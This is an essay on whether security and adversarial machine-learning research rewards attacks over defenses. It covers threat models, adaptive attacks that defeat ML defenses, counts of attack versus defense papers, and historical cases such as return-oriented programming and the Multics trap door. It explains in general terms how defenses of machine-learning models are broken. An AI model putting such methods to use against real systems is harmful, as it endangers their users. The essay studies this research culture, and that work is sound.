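# Attack-focused publication culture in computer security and adversarial machine learning

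## Attack, defense and the question of what gets rewarded

Computer security is the study of how to keep computer systems working as their owners and users want, even when someone is trying to make them do otherwise. Some researchers look for ways to make systems fail, such as by reading private data, forging a signature or taking over a machine. Others build defenses against these attacks. Adversarial machine learning has the same division of labor, but studies systems that learn their behavior from data, such as image classifiers, spam filters and chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count both attacks and the design of systems that withstand them as part of the field.

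Academic researchers earn most of their credit by publishing. An attack paper mainly shows or improves a way of making a system fail, while a defense paper mainly offers a way to prevent, detect, limit or rule out such failures. It is logically easier to show that a system can fail than to show that it cannot, and critics suspect that this difference draws able people toward attacks. Supporters of the culture answer that nobody knows whether a system is safe until skilled people have tried hard to break it. The two sides disagree about whether rewarding attacks has made systems in use safer or diverted effort from practical defense.

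The question of what gets rewarded now also matters in AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In builder-breaker review, one side proposes a scheme for achieving this, the other looks for a case where it fails, and the first revises it.

### What a defense promises

No system can withstand every attack. An attacker who can change a neural network's weights, for example, can make it give any answer, even if its inputs are filtered. A defense therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants, so that others can judge the defense against it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, a claim of security is usually either impossible or trivial to refute.

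Threat models in adversarial machine learning can be stated precisely. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system takes it for a speed-limit sign. Researchers usually express the attacker's powers as a budget. Given a natural input x, the attacker may submit any x′ whose distance D(x, x′) from x is at most some small number ε. Under one common choice of distance, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse mistake.

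An attack counts as a break only if it stays within these limits. If the designers promise security against changes up to a size of 1.5 on one scale, and an attacker succeeds with changes measured on a different scale, Carlini and colleagues do not regard the result as a break, because the designers promised nothing about such changes. They still regard it as useful research, since it may show that the defense has little practical worth.

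The attacker's knowledge is the part of the threat model with the longest history. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. Citizendium's encyclopedia article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* also gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system." Kerckhoffs was referring to the secrecy of the tables, code books and devices. The key, which correspondents could memorize and change at will, stayed secret. He reasoned that too many people hold the equipment, and that the enemy may capture it in any engagement.

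Kerckhoffs also explained why French officers trusted bad ciphers, and his explanation reads like an early case for rewarding people who break systems. He complained that professors were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker would open within an hour, and he blamed this partly on the complete lack of serious work on codebreaking. He described a coded dispatch from a military attaché that reached the ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister had no key and asked a staff officer to try without one. The officer, who Kerckhoffs says was fortunately the minister's own son, read it a few hours later.

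Computer scientists adopted the principle under the name "open design". In a 1975 paper reproduced in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that an open design lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering it, and that keeping the design of a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. They noted that some people, mostly with a background in military security, agreed that a mechanism should not rely on the attacker's ignorance but still wanted to hide its design to make attacks harder and increase the attacker's risk of getting caught.

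Carlini and colleagues allow a defender of a machine-learning model to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who can guess the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector.

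Attackers who know a defense will plan around it, so testing a defense requires an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs against that particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. The need is clearest when a defense defeats standard attacks by accident. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which tiny changes to the input raise the model's error fastest. If a designer makes the gradient useless, even unintentionally, off-the-shelf attacks fail and the defense looks strong. But all the images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by other means, such as submitting inputs and observing the labels. Cryptographers set a higher standard with formal definitions of security that cover all possible attackers within some limit on computing power, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

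### One open window in a house of fifty

Suppose the owner of a house with fifty windows says that nobody can get in, but one window is open. A burglar who finds it has refuted her, and anyone can check by looking. A burglar who tries ten windows at random and finds them shut has learned very little, because he would miss the open one four times out of five. Even after he finds forty-nine shut, the last may be open. If all fifty are shut, nobody can get in through those windows that day, but there may be a cellar hatch or a window the owner didn't count.

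Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make the same point in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they note that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defense, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Herley (2016) explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A bad outcome can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security is a claim about an unlimited future. A year without incident may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. Pavlovic (2015), in *Towards a Science of Trust*, compares security claims to scientific theories, which experiments can refute but never finally prove, and concludes that every security claim has a lifetime.

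Real systems have too many possible inputs for a defender to test them all. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may move each number up or down by as many as 8 steps on a scale of 256, a common budget in the literature, there are 17 choices for each number, and the total number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. Random testing is inadequate even at much smaller scales. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

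The quantity a defender would like to know is easy to write down:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the model, y is the right answer and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The maximum is over every x′ within the attacker's budget, and E averages over natural inputs x. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate the average, but the maximum usually can't be computed exactly for a large model. Every attack gives a lower bound on the maximum. A stronger attack may raise that bound, and a failed attack does not lower the true value.

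This is why a successful attack makes such a clear-cut paper. Others can rerun the demonstration, and later work does not undo it. A defense paper typically reports that its authors tried to break their own scheme and could not. Reviewers then have to judge how hard they tried, knowing that the authors had every reason to hope for failure. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to change their mindset once they have built a defense and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. Even if the defense survives that effort, a later attack may break it.

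### Tested, proved or built in

How provisional a defense is depends on the support for it. A heuristic defense has been tested against known attacks but has no proof. Its designers have only a lower bound on the worst case in the formula, and they hope the true value is not much higher.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack inside a stated threat model can succeed on a given input. The proof puts an upper bound on the damage such attacks can do on that input, but attacks outside the model may still break the defense. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* of the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher for general use, describes a candidate called DFC whose designers offered "provable" security. The proof covered one component and some forms of attack, within a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then applied attacks from outside that model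 to reduced versions of the cipher. The designers conceded that such a cipher must be heuristically secure even without the component, but maintained that the proof added a level of protection. Herley argues that proofs in general start from assumptions about what an attacker cannot do, and that a successful attack will expose such an assumption if it is wrong.

Defense by construction means designing a system so that a whole class of failure cannot occur, which removes the need to find each instance. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that techniques for systematically excluding flaws were the subject of much research, but that no complete method yet existed for large general-purpose systems. The usual alternative was, and often still is, penetrate and patch, which means finding a system's flaws one at a time and repairing each. Attacks are part of that method. With defense by construction,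 an attack may only persuade people that the old design was hopeless, though that can be very useful if they then replace it.

### What a break can produce

The best general argument for attack work is that somebody has to look for security flaws deliberately. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors which open an unwanted path into a system go unnoticed in ordinary use, because users do not try improper paths. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), an essay on the philosophy of the subject, develops this into a theory of progress. Drawing on Karl Popper on science and Imre Lakatos on mathematics, it argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, each of which forces a better claim.

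Often the important question is whether anybody acts on a counterexample. A break can lead to a repaired or redesigned system, when the people responsible make the change and it reaches users. It can lead to better testing, so that later evaluators know to check for the same weakness. Or it can produce nothing beyond the refutation, perhaps because nobody used the system, as is the case for many defenses that exist only as papers. The same criteria apply to cases as different as the 1974 evaluation of the Multics operating system and the language-model defenses broken in 2025.

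Attack research can improve how defenses are tested without producing defenses that work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of proposed defenses that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and credits community efforts and guidelines for the improvement. Earlier breaks had supplied much of the reason for this change. Better testing did not by itself yield defenses that worked, since the same researchers broke all thirteen that they examined.

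Repairing a flaw does not always make a system safer in use. Herley distinguishes what can happen to a system, which a break establishes, from what will happen, which determines the harm to users. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this about the road-sign attack, noting that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Herley also worries that countermeasures accumulate in response to attacks. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, because nobody can prove that a system without it is secure. He reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not prove that the password is secure. New attacks can therefore lead a field to keep adding protections without showing which ones matter.

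The charge that attack work diverts effort from defense is harder to test than any of this. Repaired systems and new tests leave a record, but nobody can observe the defenses that the same researchers would have built instead. The evidence on diversion is mostly indirect, such as counts of attack and defense papers and their citations.

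## The claim that attack papers crowd out defense

In computer science, most of the papers that matter for a researcher's career appear at conferences, where a program committee of other researchers selects them. Because a committee can check an attack more easily than a defense, critics think attack papers are easier to publish, and researchers respond by writing more of them and fewer defense papers. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) makes this complaint about AI security and tries to support it with numbers.

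### How researchers earn credit

According to Zhang, novelty is easier to achieve in attack papers than in defense papers. An attack paper can count as new because it finds a new weakness, applies a known technique to a new target, such as a newly released language model, or shows that a system fails under previously untested conditions. Zhang cites a review by Meeus and colleagues of membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They described a surge of such attacks on language models after the release of the GPT models, and found that many of the papers had weak or flawed evaluations.

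Reviewers also judge the two kinds of paper by different tests. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while a defense has to work across many models, datasets and adaptive attackers without making the system much slower or less accurate. Zhang's example comes from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send each other only updates to it, to keep their data private. Some attacks reconstruct the private data from the updates. They work best when an update comes from a single training example, a condition that strongly favors the attacker, but a defense has to be shown to work in broader and more realistic settings.

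Judging defenses more strictly than attacks is partly fair, since a defense that works on three models out of four leaves users of the fourth without protection. Leniency toward attacks is harder to justify, because accepting an attack demonstrated only under easy conditions lets the threat look worse than it is, and later defenders must then address it.

Attack papers also make better stories because they show that a system people trusted rests on a false assumption. Defense papers face a further difficulty because defenses can interfere with one another. Zhang cites work by Duddu and colleagues showing that a method that makes a model more robust may weaken its privacy.

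Defenses can also take more resources to develop than attacks. Researchers can steal a neural network by using fairly accessible laboratory equipment to measure physical side effects of the chip that runs it, but preventing this may require new hardware, which is much harder for a university group to develop. Companies do a good deal of this kind of defensive work but have little reason to publish it. When Nayan and colleagues reviewed the theft of models from users' devices, they knew of no industry defenses against several kinds of attack. Such defenses may not exist, or companies may keep them private. For these reasons, the published literature would contain more attacks than defenses even if reviewers had no preference.

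### Counting the papers

Zhang examined 16 systematization papers, which are reviews that organize the research on a fairly mature topic. All of them dealt with the security or privacy of AI, and nearly all came from leading security conferences. Zhang classified the works they cite as attacks, defenses or others by main contribution, usually from the title and the review's description and sometimes from the abstract. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attacks for each defense. Zhang also counted the relevant papers in 21 other surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes and speech recognition. Zhang could compute a ratio for 15 of these, and the mean ratio was 2.15.

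These figures describe what selected reviews cite, as Zhang acknowledges, and may differ from what the field as a whole publishes. A review's subject largely determines its ratio. One review covers black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see inside it, and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another covers certified defenses and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. The table below recalculates the overall ratio from Zhang's figures for each review. It counts a paper once for each review that cites it, so the ratio in the first row is higher than 1.24.

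| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.4 |
| Without the certified-defense review | 768 | 401 | 1.9 |
| Without the black-box-attack review | 615 | 558 | 1.1 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.5 |
| All 16, with labels swapped in the facial-recognition review | 752 | 598 | 1.3 |

The last row concerns how to label one review, which covers tools that keep facial-recognition systems from identifying people. Zhang counts these tools as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but the people who use them would probably call them protection. Counting them as defenses instead lowers the overall ratio from 1.40 to 1.26.

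Attacks outnumber defenses in every row, though only barely in one. Twelve of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defenses (eleven according to Zhang's text), and the median review cites about 1.8 attacks for each defense. The evidence supports a moderate lean toward attacks, at least in the topics reviewers chose to write about.

The mean of 2.15 for the other surveys is less reliable because an average of ratios exaggerates whichever number is on top. If one survey cites five attacks for each defense and another cites five defenses for each attack, the average of the two ratios is 2.6, although the pair is balanced. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives about 1.7 attacks for each defense. The average omits a sixteenth survey, on making trained models forget particular data, for which Zhang's appendix lists 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Including it brings the ratio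 down to about 1.5.

Zhang's comparison of conferences is more informative. Among the papers that the 16 reviews cite, security conferences and journals published 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, while AI venues published 332 and 297. The attack-to-defense ratio was 3.5 at USENIX Security and 3.0 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, two of the leading security conferences. At the main general machine-learning conferences, it was 0.82 for NeurIPS, 0.84 for ICML and 0.95 for ICLR. Computer-vision conferences leaned heavily toward attacks, with a ratio of 4.6 at CVPR and 17 at ECCV, though ECCV's ratio probably rests on very few defense papers. The choice of reviews also affects these numbers. For instance, the certified-defense review probably supplies many of the defense papers at the machine-learning conferences.

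Still, the leading general machine-learning conferences seem to publish slightly more defenses than attacks, so a shortage of proposed defenses cannot be the only problem there. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses in thirteen papers, and more papers like those would have improved Zhang's ratio without protecting anyone.

It also matters what the attacks target. In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), a co-author of several of the works described earlier, claims in passing to have co-written more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than the rest of the community combined. If this self-reported tally is roughly right, most attack papers in that area probably target models with no special defense, and only a few people do much of the testing of defenses. Zhang's count does not separate the two kinds of attack paper, although a defender needs attacks on defenses and may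 have little use for another attack on an undefended model.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field must learn how systems fail before it can protect them, so an early surplus of attacks is healthy. Zhang replies that the gap opened around 2016 and widened until about 2021, when it should have been closing. This reply is weaker than it sounds because the gap is a difference between two counts, which widens in a growing field even if their ratio stays the same. The narrowing after 2022 is also weak evidence, since reviews take time to write and cite few recent papers. Zhang argues more convincingly that researchers have studied some areas, such as adversarial examples and membership inference, for so long that another attack now adds less than a stronger defense would.

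None of this measures what reviewers prefer. Acceptance rates for comparable attack and defense papers would, as would a survey of program committees, but Zhang has neither. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) mentions a study by Klemmer and colleagues that found a gap between what researchers value and what venues reward, but that study was about how openly usable-security researchers report their methods. There is anecdotal evidence of the opposite preference. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang of Columbia University describe a "distaste" for attack papers among researchers who design processors and operating systems. They had heard respected colleagues ask whether finding a bug was really computer science, though they admit that their sample was statistically insignificant.

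### One more bug, or a new kind of attack

The complaint is older than Zhang's count. In a 2013 editorial, the computer scientist Fred Schneider accepted that somebody has to uncover vulnerabilities but warned that "we should be careful not to portray the activity as research." Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quote him in describing a growing feeling that the field publishes too many attack papers. They also report remarks from *Impact of Academic Security Research*, a panel at the 2016 ACM CCS security conference in Vienna. The cryptographer Bart Preneel, a panelist, thought the urgency people felt about publishing attacks was unfounded. Andrew Myers, a co-chair of the program committee, compared security to medicine and said from the floor that publishing attacks did little to make the patient better.

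Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, made the case to practitioners in his 2017 keynote at Black Hat, a conference known for live demonstrations of attacks. "We have perfected the art of finding problems over and over again," he said, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2017), and he complained that the field did this without addressing the root issues. He thought that researchers admired complicated attacks, while real attackers used the simplest method that worked and most people were harmed by ordinary problems such as reused passwords.

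tl;dr sec's *Stepping Up Our Game* summarizes the talk, in which Stamos used the early public cloud as his example. Companies there rent computers that they share with other customers, and researchers gave prominent talks on highly technical ways for one customer to break into another's space. Stamos granted that this work made the cloud safer in the long run, but he said it also scared off companies that would have been more secure in the cloud. The cloud's real problems were duller, such as employees with overly powerful accounts and passwords written into software. He wanted researchers to eliminate whole classes of bugs, much as the security engineer Marcus Ranum had in his essay against penetrate and patch. Facebook promised $1 million for new defensive research in 2018. Stamos did not want attack research to stop. He called good defense "the child of offensive research," but said the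 balance was "a little bit off."

People who defend attack papers mostly agree that some are worthless. Carlini recalls finding at least a hundred flaws in websites in the early 2010s. He reported them privately and did not write papers about them, because others had nothing to learn from any particular one. He published when a flaw belonged to a new class that other developers would otherwise repeat. David Basin and Srdjan Capkun argued in 2012 for the research value of attacks that bring broad new insight, and Herley and van Oorschot similarly distinguish papers that exploit one programming error from papers that reveal a new class of attack.

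Their example of a new class is return-oriented programming. In the classic attack on a program written in C, the attacker sends more data than the program has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, including the return address, which determines where the processor goes when the current function ends. The attacker hides machine code in the data and changes the return address to point to it. Hardware and operating-system makers responded by marking memory that holds data as non-executable, so that the processor would not run the injected code.

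In 2007 and 2008, Hovav Shacham and his colleagues showed that an attacker can make a program carry out almost any computation without injecting code. Many people had assumed that an attacker who could not inject code could not make a program do anything malicious, although some attackers could already redirect a program to whole functions in its standard library. Shacham and his colleagues generalized that technique. Their attacker injects only a list of addresses. Each address leads to a few instructions that are already in the program and end with a return, which sends the processor to the next address on the list. With enough of these fragments, the attacker can perform the computation using only legitimate code, so non-executable memory is not a sufficient defense by itself.

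An attack can also change what people think an attacker may do. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed a protocol for two people to confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only he can read them. Bob sends back her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. She returns his number, encrypted for Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice because nobody else could have read it.

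Eighteen years later, Gavin Lowe showed how this fails if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, Mallory. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, so Mallory forwards it to her. Alice thinks it came from Mallory, decrypts Bob's number and returns it to Mallory, who can now send it to Bob and impersonate Alice. The protocol withstood outsiders who listened in and forged messages, but it failed against a legitimate user who cheated. Bob can prevent the attack by including his own name in his reply, and people who design such protocols now routinely consider cheating insiders.

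Some valuable attacks use ordinary bugs. Sethumadhavan and Tang discuss researchers who remotely took control of cars, including functions such as the brakes. The researchers got in through a buffer overflow, the same kind of error as in the classic attack above, but their important discovery was that carmakers had not separated the circuits that control the car from the ones connected to the internet. Sethumadhavan and Tang credit the work with better security in newer vehicles. They also describe a 2015 attack by their own group that let a web page spy on other activity on a computer through the processor's shared hardware. Several major browsers added protections, using an approach that a 2012 paper had already suggested. Sethumadhavan and Tang have an interest in telling the story this way, but if their account is accurate, the attack helped get an already published defense into browsers.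 This fits another objection that Zhang takes seriously, that the shortage may be of people who turn defensive ideas into working protection, not of defense papers.

Attack work may also train defenders. In *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says that when he sees a security design by someone he doesn't know, he first asks what the designer has broken, since anyone can design a system they can't break themselves. If he is right, some of the time spent on attacks helps researchers build better defenses later. This is a good reason for students to practice breaking things, but they can do that without conferences publishing the results.

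Herley and van Oorschot suggest asking what belief an attack tests. An attack teaches people much more if they thought the system was secure than if everyone already thought it insecure. By this standard, return-oriented programming was a major result. One more attack on an undefended image classifier usually isn't, because few specialists still expect such classifiers to resist. An attack can also show what defenders must do, but many attack papers leave this unclear. A paper may demonstrate that some physical signal leaks a secret without discussing who should protect against it and in what circumstances.

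### Whether defense can be a science

Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than reviewers' preferences. At the Defense Department's request, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, looked for principles that could make computer security more scientific. According to Herley and van Oorschot, its 2010 report found that researchers had no generally accepted way to report experiments so that others could reproduce them. JASON did not expect to find fundamental laws like those of physics, because people build computer systems and keep changing them.

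JASON called computer security "science in the presence of adversaries." *Validating Computer Security Methods* (Roque 2017) explains the difficulty by citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that a physicist need not fear that nature will discover his methods and change its behavior in response. Attackers do discover defenders' methods and adapt to them. An experiment may show that a spam filter stops nearly all of today's spam, but spammers can test their messages against the filter and change them, so next month's result may be very different.

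Herley's argument that no observation can show a measure to be unnecessary also applies to the rule that a secure password must have at least eight characters, including digits and symbols. A supporter of the rule can try to avoid this problem by defining a secure password as one that withstands, say, 10^14 guesses. Some conditions are then necessary, but only because they follow from the definition, and nobody can learn from them whether an intruder will get into the account.

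The password rules show how long an untested claim can last. In the late 1970s, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended mixing in digits and symbols because users were choosing ordinary English words. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was sensible but made it hard to see what users chose under the rule. Herley and van Oorschot found few apparent attempts over the next three decades to check whether the mixing rule worked, while organizations put great effort into making users comply. When researchers did check, they found that the rules had not had the predicted effect.

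When a defense paper claims that a measure "improves security", often no test could prove the claim wrong, so passing a test does little to support it. Herley and van Oorschot point out that claims about outcomes can be tested. For example, a researcher could compare the number of break-ins on accounts with and without a measure. Such measurements are rare, partly because companies hold the data and have reasons to keep it private. Conferences might do more for defense by rewarding this kind of evidence than by accepting more proposals that lack it.

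Mathematical proof seems to offer defenders another kind of solid result, but Herley and van Oorschot object that a proof concerns a mathematical model, whereas attackers face a real machine. Whether the two match is a question of fact that no proof can settle. They are disputing claims like that of the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who wrote that proof rules out even the shortcuts for an attacker that "we have not yet even imagined." They cite SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers. One variant had a security proof, but researchers were able to attack it because the model had left out how real programs report errors. By sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching the different ways the receiving computer failed, they could gradually recover some of the original message.

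The same thing happened to seL4, a small operating-system core and one of the most thoroughly verified programs ever written. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes how seL4's developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code, including a proof that it kept data confidential. Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on processors that guess which instructions they will need next and start work early. The guesses leave small timing differences that can reveal secrets, and the proof had not covered timing.

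Herley and van Oorschot still see a use for proofs, because a proof reduces a general worry about a system to a short list of assumptions to examine. Certified defenses in machine learning have their own limits.

Some researchers think this critique is too gloomy. Böhme accepts that a proof cannot guarantee how a real system will behave, but argues that attacks can narrow the gap between the two. After Spectre, for example, the developers of seL4 know that a model of confidentiality must include timing, and they can extend theirs. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, return to Pavlovic's comparison of security claims to scientific theories. They describe protocols that expert committees analyzed for years and standardized, but that other experts broke once they were in use. Usually the proof and the attack were both logically correct but were about different things.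 Still, Pavlovic and Seidel concede that security researchers' incentives do not always favor a more secure world.

According to Usman and colleagues, Jonathan Spring and his co-authors go further and hold that security already works as a science. On their view, a science can proceed by careful observation, by explaining the mechanisms behind what is observed, and by combining several methods, without universal laws or strict falsification. Research on return-oriented programming fits this description well, since it explained how a whole family of attacks worked and which assumption had made them possible. Many of the attack papers in Zhang's count may fit it much less well, but Zhang's labels record only whether each paper was about attack or defense, so sorting them would require reading them for what they explain.

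## The Multics evaluation of 1974 and the argument over "penetrate and patch"

Multics was an operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric designed in the mid-1960s as a "computer utility", one large machine that many customers would share. Some of them might be rivals, so the designers planned from the start to keep users out of one another's files. But they conceded in a 1965 paper that the system "does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage." Van Vleck quotes the paper in *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history that he and other Multics developers compiled. Honeywell took over Multics around 1970, along with General Electric's computer business.

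The US Air Force wanted to keep classified data on Multics. Its Data Services Center in the Pentagon served people whose clearances ranged from none to top secret, and hoped to put them all on one machine. The military did not trust any existing operating system to keep such users apart, so it usually ran a whole computer at the level of its most secret data and cleared every user to that level. An expert panel thought this practice might cost the Air Force an extra $100 million a year.

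The Air Force proposed a research project to strengthen Multics, but Honeywell declined because it thought the system was secure enough. Two officers who knew Multics well then analyzed its security. Major Roger Schell had written his doctoral thesis on it at MIT, and Lieutenant Paul Karger had worked on it there as an undergraduate. They wrote in their 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, that they did the analysis to provide evidence that Multics needed significant improvement.

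### The attack and the trap door

Karger and Schell attacked Multics machines at MIT and at Honeywell's site in Phoenix. They bought computer time on both as ordinary customers and used no privileged accounts. At MIT any user could read the source code. They first tested their attacks on an Air Force copy of Multics in Rome, New York, so that mistakes would not expose them at MIT. The flaws they found let them change the operating system's own programs, decrypt password files, and alter the modification dates on files to hide what they had done. They kept the password files in a safe and published nothing until the repairs were complete.

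They also wanted to know whether someone could plant a trap door, hidden code that lets in whoever knows about it, in Multics and have Honeywell deliver it to customers. They put one into the development system at MIT and later confirmed that Honeywell had shipped it to the Air Force's own machine in the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Their report briefly hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

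Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-made trap door. Karger and Schell had built an earlier one, which never shipped, that opened only for someone who supplied a particular key, so testers would not trigger it by accident. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that customers could try to remove trap doors by recompiling the system, but Karger and Schell pointed out that the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, could contain a trap door too. Such a compiler could insert another trap door into the operating system and copy its own into new versions of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, where he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document."

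### What Honeywell improved

In their June 1974 report, Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was significantly better designed than its contemporaries but not certifiably secure. They thought it could serve a "benign" setting in which every user had at least a secret clearance. They called restructuring essential for open use, with uncleared users and professional attackers.

By then Honeywell had agreed to the smaller improvements. Its design for them is dated December 1973, six months before the report came out, so the company changed its mind before publication. The break-in was probably not the only reason. Van Vleck notes that some of the money came from a Honeywell group that hoped to sell computers to the Pentagon.

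The main improvement attached a secrecy level to every file and a clearance to every user. A user with a secret clearance could not read a top-secret file, even if its owner gave permission. Someone working at top secret could not write into a secret file, since that could leak information to people with lower clearances. Honeywell included the mechanism in the standard product for all customers. Karger and Schell think this mattered a great deal, because people who wrote applications for Multics had to make them work with the controls, while developers for other systems often did not know that an optional security package existed.

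In the early 1980s a new center within the National Security Agency began rating commercial operating systems. Its criteria, known as the Orange Book, ran from D (lowest) to A1 (highest), and Multics received a B2, the third-highest rating, in September 1985. The rating has limits as independent evidence. Olin Sibert, a consultant on the evaluation team, recalls "some effort" to write the criteria so that Multics could pass. He also says the team relied heavily on Honeywell's promises of further testing and documentation, which the company did not keep because it canceled Multics in June 1986. But Marvin Schaefer, a senior official at the center, remembers evaluators going out of their way to find fault with Multics.

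The evaluators also attacked Multics, ten years after Karger and Schell's report. Between February and July 1984 they listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70, of which about a quarter were exploitable. Sibert had been highly confident that they would find nothing serious, but on the evening after the first day's brainstorming he wrote an attack on a flaw in the most privileged part of the system, and he demonstrated it the next day. The team eventually found five flaws that allowed a user to take over the whole machine. Finding these five took between one and two person-years. All were programming slips, and Honeywell repaired them.

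### The rebuild that the government stopped

The restructuring that Karger and Schell wanted was based on the reference monitor, an idea Schell had introduced in 1972. A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks every attempt by a program to access data. It works only if no program can tamper with it or bypass it, and people can trust it only if it is small enough to analyze completely. A security kernel is the hardware and software that implements the reference monitor.

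Multics had nothing so compact. Its most privileged part, ring 0, contained about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and other trusted programs added about 10,000 more. Much of this code had nothing to do with security. For example, the designers had put the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to other code it needs, in ring 0 for speed. A mistake anywhere in ring 0 could expose the entire system, and the mixture of functions made it infeasible to verify that there were none.

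Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, began designing a kernel for Multics. Jerome Saltzer, whose 1975 paper with Michael Schroeder argued for open design, led the MIT team. In August 1976 the government ordered the Air Force to stop its computer security work, including this project. Karger and Schell attribute the order to Air Force Systems Command, and Van Vleck to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Both accounts could be right if the order came down through the chain of command. Karger and Schell, who had a stake in the project, say that it was going well, was cheap by Defense Department standards and had wide support among users in all three services.

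The order may not have been the only obstacle. Van Vleck says the prototypes looked likely to shrink ring 0 by half but would have made Multics noticeably slower, and Honeywell lacked the resources to solve this. Sales did not fund the work either. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, argues that Multics was an excellent answer to the problems of 1964 when Honeywell announced it commercially in 1973. It was expensive and tied to special hardware, while smaller computers were becoming cheap enough for each department to buy its own.

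### Why Multics had few buffer overflows

In the published history of Multics security problems, Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows, the error behind the classic attack on C programs. The main reason was the programming language, PL/I. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a piece of text, and a simple copying routine continues until it reaches that byte, even if the text is longer than the space reserved for it. In PL/I, the programmer must specify a maximum length for every piece of text, and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. Karger and Schell write that a PL/I programmer "would have to work very hard to program a buffer overflow error."

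The hardware made the remaining mistakes harder to exploit. Multics already marked data as non-executable. Writing past the end of a memory segment caused an error instead of spilling into the next one. The stack, which holds return addresses, grew in the opposite direction from the stacks on most later machines, so an overflow there would run into unused space and miss the current function's return address.

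The developers had considered BCPL, an ancestor of C, but had settled on PL/I by 1969, several years before Karger and Schell began their evaluation. No attack on Multics prompted the choice. PL/I's protection was incomplete. Sibert recalls that one of the five critical flaws of 1984 was a routine that used a number supplied by the user as a position in a table without checking the table's length, so the user could write data past the end. A language that checked every such access, as modern memory-safe languages do, would have prevented this.

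Unix and Windows became dominant without most of the protections designed into Multics from the start, and in 2002 Karger and Schell noted that many operating systems had only recently begun to make data non-executable. In 1972, a panel that Schell convened had already described buffer overflows and how to prevent them, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay.

### Ranum's essay and a reply

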